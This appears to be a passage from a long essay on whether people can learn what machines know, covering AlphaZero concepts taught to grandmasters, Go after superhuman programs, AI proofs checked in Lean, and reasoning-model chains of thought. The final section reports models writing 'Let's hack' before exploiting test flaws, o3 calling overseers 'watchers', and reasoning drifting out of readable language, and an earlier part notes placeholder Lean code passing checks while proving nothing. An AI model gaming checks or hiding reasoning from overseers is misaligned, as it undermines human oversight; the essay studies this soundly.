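Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, ran a test of this kind with chess grandmasters. AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It still learned much of what people know. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal states. Schut and colleagues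 looked for what AlphaZero had learned beyond those concepts, including both knowledge people lack and new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge.

### Finding a concept in the activations

Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations, an assumption researchers also make about language models. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

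Nobody could label examples of a concept that nobody knew, so the researchers relied on AlphaZero's own choices. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a branching tree of possible continuations. It ends up with one preferred line of play and many that it rates lower. If there is a plan behind the preferred line, some concept should be more present along that line than along the others. The researchers therefore looked for a direction v that solves this problem:

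minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a worse one, and ‖v‖₁ for the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v. Keeping this sum small forces most of the numbers to zero, so the direction depends on only a few activations. (A list of nothing but zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version also has to demand some minimum difference.)

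Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 4, 1 and 2 on the preferred line and 1, 1 and 3 on the worse one. The direction (1, 0, 0) passes because the preferred line scores higher on it, 4 against 1, while (0, 0, 1) fails because the preferred line scores lower, 2 against 3. The real layers have up to 16,384 activations, and the researchers compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves. When a plan worked by preventing something, they reversed the inequality, so the preferred line had to score lower.

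The researchers also chose positions likely to need an advanced idea. They took two versions of AlphaZero 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker, and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move.

### Keeping what was new and teachable

Many directions found this way match a concept people already know, or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each concept to a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought students to a level that ordinary self-play training would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps to reach. The teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

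The researchers then tested the remaining concepts for novelty. They fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection. They tried to reconstruct each candidate concept from each set, and kept it only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This test removed 27.1% of those concepts. At these rates, about 24 of every 1,000 concepts would pass the first stage, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

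The novelty test is weaker than it sounds because it detects what grandmasters play, not what they know. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games contained 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's play contains something extra. But the test can't distinguish a grandmaster who has never thought of an idea from one who knows it and avoids it because he thinks it is bad.

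### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on a separate set of three or four concepts, thirteen in all. For each concept, a player first tried to solve four positions, then studied the same four alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried four new ones. The researchers never told the players which positions belonged to which concept, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

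| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 |

The last row contains an error, since 7 of 15 would be a gain of about 9 points. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), shows this player improving from 38% to 44%, and 44% matches 7 of 16.

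Together the players went from solving a quarter of the positions to almost half. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error (the likely size of chance variation in that average) of 0.12. That looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.31 for thirteen whole-number changes with this pattern and average. Chance alone would still be unlikely to explain the gain, but the result is much less certain than reported.

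In one of the positions, White brings out a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster put it on e3, following the ordinary advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5, where Black can drive it away with a pawn move to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose, but the pawn move has left Black's king less safe after castling.

A few moves later White lets Black capture the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. Chess players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate. Here White just keeps developing pieces, and the weakness near Black's king makes up for the lost queen over time. If the pawn were still on its starting square, White would be losing.

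Grandmasters are used to provoking a weakness, giving up a queen and developing pieces, but AlphaZero combines these in an unfamiliar way. In a second position for the same concept, White gives up a pawn beside its own king to open the board. One grandmaster called that idea useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive ends, often by placing pieces better. Even so, one grandmaster solved none of the concept's four positions before studying it, and two of four new ones afterwards.

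In the final round the grandmasters had nothing to look up, unlike the chemists who looked up which proteins were "flum" and never learned to recognise one. If the gains are real, the players had learned to recognise something for themselves. It is harder to tell how well they understood it, because a player can choose the right move without being able to state the idea. The reverse also happened. In the 2023 version, some players mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. They thought of the move but misjudged its value, which can be explained without assuming they lacked a concept.

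### How far the result goes

With only four players, a couple of lucky answers make a visible difference to the results. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that positions varied in difficulty and that the players may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A player who noticed that AlphaZero keeps passing up the obvious attack could improve on every concept without learning any of them. The researchers respond that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. They probably do, but these players initially missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves, so they may still have learned something general about its style.

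As a control, the researchers trained some student networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these learned less than those trained on a concept's positions. But the networks trained on a concept's positions also did better on random positions, so even the networks seem to have learned something broader than one concept. The same comparison with grandmasters would have been informative, but it would have required more top grandmasters.

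The study also cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because its teaching stage kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn. The rejected concepts might include some that were too strange for any student, along with familiar and useless ones. But the student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero, and a concept that was easy for it could still have been impossible for a human. The grandmasters' progress was therefore not guaranteed, and it is modest but real evidence that people could learn some concepts they had not yet learned. Their lack of progress on five concepts is not good evidence that those concepts are unlearnable, since the players had only four examples of each and limited time.

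Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represent human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, accuracy falls to 50–65%, which they describe as a drift toward "alien representations". Familiar concepts are harder to find in those layers, but people may still be able to learn the concepts that are there. Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters concepts that came from AlphaZero's late layers.

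It would help if a machine could put its ideas into words. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that game-playing models can now justify their moves in English. But a fluent justification may teach nothing, so Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, score an explanation by how well its ideas carry over to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly badly, often because they only described what was on the board. Press and Golubev then had the same models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not in another, much as Schut and colleagues had compared lines of play, but in ordinary language. This nearly tripled the average score, and the method also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi (Japanese chess). The next step would be to test whether such explanations help players improve.

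### Go players after AlphaGo

There is much more evidence from Go, because professionals have studied with superhuman programs for years. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's best move. Each move's score was 100 minus that reduction in percentage points, so a move with a 48% chance of winning scored 96 if KataGo's move had a 52% chance.

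The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave recorded sequences earlier in the game. Before superhuman programs, a move that created a new sequence scored about 0.6 points worse on average than other moves. Afterwards the difference fell to about 0.1 points.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the machine's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at cases where memory would not help. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. The players had evidently learned something they could apply to new positions. The study doesn't identify which concepts they learned, and since every professional went through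 the same change at about the same time, it can't completely separate the effect of the programs from other causes.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, tracked the standard opening patterns that players use in the corners of the board, some of them developed over centuries. The patterns that dominated before 2017, when the first superhuman program became publicly available, quickly fell out of use. One that had almost never appeared before became the most popular, and soon made up 18.7% of all patterns played. Variety also declined, as the share of the four most common patterns rose from 8–13% to 37%. This decline is compatible with the increase in new sequences if players now choose from fewer corner patterns but combine them in new ways across the whole board.

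The strongest professionals changed their openings the most. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs rate moves without explaining them, so players must already know a lot to work out why a suggested move is good. Top players may also have more reason to study with a program, since few people can teach them.

People have not caught up with the machines in Go either. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game only in July 2026, and he started that game with a two-stone advantage, according to Cheon Byeong-hyeok (2026) in *Segye Ilbo*. Shin had lost the first game of the match badly and went on to win the deciding third, Kang Seong-jeon (2026) reported in the *Electronic Times*. Some of the remaining gap may come from concepts that players have yet to learn, but some certainly comes from calculation, which teaching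 cannot fix, because a program can examine thousands of continuations while a person examines a few.

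## Machine proofs that are checked before they are understood

Mathematicians ran into calculation beyond human reach half a century ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours, took the smallest such map, and established two facts about it:

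1. It must contain at least one pattern of countries from a list of more than 1,400.
2. It can't contain any of them, because a four-colouring of some smaller map would then give a four-colouring of this one too.

These facts contradict each other, so no map needs five colours. A reader can follow that much in a few minutes. But a computer took over a thousand hours to establish the second fact by working through the list pattern by pattern, and nobody could check all of its work by hand.

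In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof had changed what they meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a competent reader can read all of it and see that the conclusion follows. Appel and Haken's readers had to take the computer's part of the argument on trust. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician named Simon, who writes out his proofs at first but later only reports that he has checked a result. Since he always seems to be right, the other Martians start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon.

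Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveyability matters only because people need some way to check a proof. If they find another reliable way, a proof too long to survey is still a proof in the old sense. Teller's reply succeeds if the only concern is being certain that a theorem is true. But people who read a proof often also learn why the theorem is true, and a different method of checking may not teach them that.

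### What a proof checker establishes

Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and were still only 99% certain of it. Hales then led a project to turn it into a formal proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check takes so many steps that a computer usually does it. The Kepler conjecture and the four-colour theorem now have formal proofs.

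Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. It is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check, as Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A small program called the kernel accepts a finished proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules or from something already proved. Authors can build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that human experts have vetted.

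The kernel gives no credit for insight. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that if someone claimed 131 × 137 was four million, he wouldn't need a calculator to know better, because two odd numbers can't have an even product. Every odd number is twice a whole number plus one, and

(2a + 1)(2b + 1) = 2(2ab + a + b) + 1

which is odd again. Long multiplication gives 17,947, and that refutes the claim just as surely, but it is no help with the next pair of numbers. Lean would accept either refutation. In Buzzard's view, people understand a result when they have absorbed the idea behind it well enough to work the result out again for themselves.

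In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, Buzzard sets out four questions to ask before trusting Lean code that an AI has written:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement, with no change to its definitions?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

A person has to answer the first question, because Lean can't check a statement against what its author meant. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

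A statement can also be too long to read comfortably. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

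Kernel bugs are rarer, but they do occur. In July 2026 a Lean proof appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple arithmetical procedure. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel, and a separate checker accepted it too, as Paulson (2026) recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the checker and that proof under close human supervision, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Lean's official kernel then checked the proof, so confidence in con-leche rests partly on the kernel it is meant to check. Mathematicians therefore run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages,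 because a single bug is unlikely to affect them all.

Even a perfect check covers only the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October 2026 that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. In such a case the theorem is secure, but the computer has not checked the written proof.

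### From the unit distance problem to the October proofs

People have sometimes understood a machine's proof very quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof used class field towers, which number theorists had developed for quite different purposes. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and put it into ordinary mathematical language in a companion paper published the same day.

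*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that formal checking was slower in this case. One automated attempt filled gaps in Lean's number theory with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. Another team finished a formal version only by assuming the two deepest results it needed.

The pace increased in October, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, and three of those without it have since been retracted because of a sign error. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

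On 5 October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. Standard methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could reduce either exponent by a fixed amount, and used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that both assumptions are false, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The exponents fall to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

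For a list of a million numbers, n² is only about 1% larger than n^1.9992, so the new method will not noticeably speed up anyone's software. The result is valuable because it shows that the barrier never existed, but what people may learn from how the proof works matters more.

OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture the next day, with a Lean version. A unique game is a puzzle in which each rule connects two unknowns, and the value of either one determines the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard (very probably impossible to do quickly in every case) to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Moshkovitz evidently understood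 enough of the proof to recognise that.

Some of the difficulty came from bad writing. Even experts found most of the OpenAI papers hard to read, according to a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon. One reader asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted on 26 October. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". There are 2ⁿ possible choices. Under the hypothesis, a clever algorithm could reduce the base of this exponential, but its running time would still grow exponentially with n. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also posted a refutation, whose core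 algorithm an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier without human input.

An algorithm may be easier to understand than most proofs, since readers can run it on a small example and watch what happens. Most researchers had assumed for two decades that no such algorithm existed, so knowing after 26 October that one did must also have helped those who looked for a simpler one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

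The hypothesis that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected frequency. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498, so the formula is off by about 130. If the hypothesis holds, the error for primes up to x is always less than

√x · ln(x) / 8π

once x reaches 2,657. For x = 1,000,000 this limit is about 550. By mid-October AI had proved a weaker version that allows larger errors. Human experts had already unpacked that proof, unlike other recent ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

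On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen years. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he called that figure a joke a few days later, and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

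Checking the proof took a day. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to trust the machine's definitions. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that it proved exactly the Mathlib statement, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

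On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a proof with the opposite problem, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Specialists could read it, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been doing so for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find.

Mathematicians who comment on Alpöge's proof mostly agree that they do not yet understand it. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Buzzard (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A result about idealised fluids came first,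 with a human-readable proof. A similar result about more realistic fluids came second, because its strategy was clear but its paper still needed work. The Riemann proof came last. After a very early look, Tao thought it seemed to draw on the full power of modern developments in the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and other fields.

Appel and Haken's readers knew the plan of the proof and lacked only the calculation. Here mathematicians must work out the plan from the code, although they can ask Alpöge for help.

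Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell, and compares Claude's approach to a chess computer's brute-force search. The judgement that no new mathematics was needed is provisional, since nobody has read most of the proof and it could contain a new idea.

Alpöge bets that most of the length is unnecessary. Long arguments have been greatly shortened before. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini used 500 pages to argue, almost successfully, that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored him, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages. The four-colour theorem is a less hopeful precedent. Twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof, four mathematicians reduced the list of patterns to 633 but still needed a computer.

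### Answers first or understanding first

Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had argued for understanding in a declaration on 11 September, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. Solving them, they argue, is only a tool for gaining insight and a rough measure of it.

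The measure used to work because people could rarely solve a famous problem without finding a new idea. Other mathematicians then explained and simplified the idea until it reached textbooks, sometimes decades later. If a machine supplies the answer without that process, the number of solved problems can rise without any gain in understanding. The Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026) summarises another worry in the declaration, that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the soil in which ideas grow. Students also learn to do research by working on problems, and they may lose that training if a machine solves the problems first.

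A week earlier Tao (2026) had given an example on Mastodon. The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluid flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations' solutions can break down. Engineers already simulate fluids well without the answer, so the problem mattered mainly for what people would learn by solving it. Tao feared that an AI solution would come in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

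Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that these objections "will not age well". He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he points out that mathematicians have long accepted arguments too large for any one of them to absorb, such as the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages. It may take many mathematicians to interpret a machine's proof, he writes, as it does with some human proofs.

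Verified answers are also useful before anyone understands them. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof confirms them all at once, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to work if a generalised form of the hypothesis was true. A programmer can rely on such a guarantee without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

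De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that such an object is fully a proof. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because people can grasp them, share them and check them without trusting anyone else. Anyone with the equipment can rerun Lean, so its users depend less on authority than Simon's Martians did. But when Buzzard compiled Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic.

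Since Nguyen and the medallists agree about the goal, they disagree largely about whether understanding will follow when the answer comes first. The case of the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports Nguyen, because simpler proofs appeared almost at once. It is weaker evidence about large proofs, which someone might have to spend years explaining when the reward for solving the problem is already gone. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, therefore proposes giving original explanations the academic credit that new proofs have had. That would address the incentive, which seems easier to fix than the rest of the medallists' complaint.

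### What kind of incomprehension, and how long it lasts

The Riemann proof is mostly unread and, in its present form, unsurveyable. It isn't untranslated, because people can learn Lean, and every definition in the code traces back to ones they already know. The Unique Games construction was new to everyone, so it was briefly an unlearned idea, like the plans that grandmasters picked up from AlphaZero.

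None of these proofs is evidence of an unlearnable idea, but they don't rule one out, since a definition can be complete and still be impossible for any reader to understand, as the printout was for the clerk. The Lean code also doesn't record how Claude chose one route over another, so mathematicians could master the proof and still know little about the thinking behind it.

Whether people can keep pace depends partly on how much they try to digest. If an expert needed a month to absorb each of OpenAI's 722 October papers, they would take sixty years of expert time. The world's mathematicians could manage that together, but not every month, and only a few specialists can read some of the papers at all. Machines can help by writing clearer versions and finding shorter proofs, though someone still has to read the result. McBurnett reports that Tao, in a summer 2026 lecture, urged mathematicians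 to put less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on digesting it, including the search for the "right proof rather than its first proof".

Park worries that too few people will be able to understand machine proofs. He calls a proof "a product" and understanding "a capacity," which people maintain only through years of training. He argues that the United States is weakening that training just as machines make it more valuable. George Washington University, for example, admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026.

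Park also wants AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form a computer can check. A weaker judge could then check a stronger reasoner, which is also the aim of some alignment methods. He acknowledges that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer the wrong question. For instance, a valid proof that a control program will never let a reservoir overflow could assume too little rain.

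The most famous results will probably find enough readers. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December, eleven days after Alpöge's announcement, to hear Thorne talk about the Riemann proof. Few of the other proofs will attract that many people, and if machines keep producing proofs at October's rate, many theorems could be checked but go unread for a long time.

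## Reasoning text that drifts away from ordinary language

A chain of thought is the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. It is closer than Lean code to a record of how the model found its answer. Most current models need this text for long reasoning because they can perform only a limited number of calculation steps for each word they produce. When a problem needs more steps in a row, the model must write down an intermediate result and read it back.

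*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes readable reasoning text as a new opportunity for AI safety, because people can see a model's plans before it acts on them. Models that were about to exploit a flaw in a test have written things like "Let's hack". The paper, whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also calls the opportunity "fragile", because the usual training does little to keep the text readable.

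### What the training rewards

Reasoning models learn largely by trial and error. They attempt problems with known answers, and training strengthens whatever they did in the successful attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives an unusually pure example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded an experimental model, R1-Zero, for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between the required markers, and for nothing else. The model tried each question 16 times, and a formula compared the attempts:

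advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts use the markers properly, so that only correctness matters, and four are correct. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the whole text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The formula does not depend on whether a person could follow the working, so a correct attempt gets 1.73 whether it is written in clear English or gibberish.

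The reasoning text mostly stays close to human language because the model learned from an enormous amount of human writing and keeps writing that way unless something changes this. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) gives two more reasons. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. The model also needs human language to write final answers that people understand, and maintaining a second language just for reasoning would be inefficient.

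The penalty can be less strict than it sounds. During R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek replaced the earlier version used as the reference point with the latest one every 400 steps, so the model could end up far from where it started through a series of small changes.

### Mixed languages and odd words

R1-Zero's accuracy on a demanding school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese, though anyone who reads both languages could follow the switches. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, so a text with 90 English words out of 100 would earn 0.9 if English was intended. This reward made R1 perform slightly worse. Switching languages may have helped the model a little,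 or the extra reward may have competed with the reward for being right.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and a related model. Words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared in the models' reasoning far more often than in ordinary web text, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some unusual words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" tended to appear in connection with breaking rules. Others changed meaning from place to place or appeared in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions".

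In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), researchers at OpenAI later traced part of this vocabulary through a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first. As training went on, the model used them more often, and they increasingly referred to whatever might be checking or grading its work from outside the task. The researchers found these terms only after extensive reading by hand. "Scoreboard" is harder to notice in a piece of logic than "marinade", because a reader might easily take it for part of the exercise.

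A later OpenAI model, GPT-5, seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, so the model has apparently turned its name into a general term, much as some people call every vacuum cleaner a Hoover.

### Does the unreadable part do any work?

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose gave 14 reasoning models hard science questions and had another language model, GPT-4o, score how difficult each chain of thought was to read, with higher scores for worse text. Models other than Anthropic's Claude often lapsed into illegible passages and then returned to clear prose for the final answer. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 averaged 4.30, and QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 3.78.

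Jose found mixed evidence on whether the illegible parts of models' reasoning are useful. When he made models answer using only the legible parts, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But when models answered the same 100 questions 100 times each, the more legible attempts were, overall, about as likely to be correct as the less legible ones.

The figures for R1 depended on which company was running the model. In Jose's main test, about 20% of R1's responses scored 7 or higher. When another researcher repeated the test through a different company, none scored above 5, and the average fell from 4.3 to 2.3. R1 also answered slightly more questions correctly in the repeat, 40.5% against 36.6%, which suggests that the first company had set up the model badly. Jose has accepted that some of the study's conclusions are now poorly supported, though the results for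 other models may be less affected.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in openly available models, and points out the limits of using a language model as the judge. The judge may give a bad score to text that is merely dense or badly organised, as a physicist's private notes might be.

The 53% drop is also hard to interpret because deleting the illegible passages removes computation as well as any meaning they had. Every word a model writes gives it another round of computation, whatever the word means. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning on some tasks (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). Deleting passages also leaves the model with a text unlike those it normally produces, which could hurt its accuracy. A better comparison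 would replace each illegible passage with an equally long string of dots. If accuracy recovered, that would mean the words themselves had not mattered.

### Shorthand, noise or undeciphered meaning

There is good reason to expect shorthand, because long chains of thought cost money. Developers therefore have an incentive to penalise length, and a model penalised for length might learn to compress its reasoning. The word "watchers" looks like an example, since it covers several possible checkers. Lem's imaginary linguists thought languages develop in this way, by shrinking sentences into words.

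Some apparent shorthand, however, doesn't reduce the number of tokens, the units in which language models process text. When another DeepSeek model, V3.2, solved puzzles about animals, it abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. The model was probably imitating the way people write hurried notes rather than inventing a more efficient notation.

Other odd words may be noise. The training formula gives every word in a successful attempt the same advantage, so a useless word that happens to appear in many successful attempts becomes more likely, as the useful ones do. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares chains of thought in general to "mumblings", like the words people mutter to jog their memory. When his laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning texts with incorrect or irrelevant ones, its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get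 worse. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps in some open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

These results make it risky to assume that every sentence in a chain of thought matters, but even by the Berkeley and Northeastern figures, 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed also acknowledged that findings from smaller, open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

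Some of the words may have a consistent meaning that people have not worked out. Nobody knew what "scoreboard" meant until somebody read enough examples, and its meaning turned out to be ordinary. "Illusions" might have a similar explanation, or several, or none. Researchers could test this by replacing such a word with a neutral one and seeing whether the model's next steps change. At present the best guess is that words like "watchers" are shorthand and many of the stranger ones are noise, and nothing in the published examples requires a concept that people lack.

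### Schulz's test for alien reasoning

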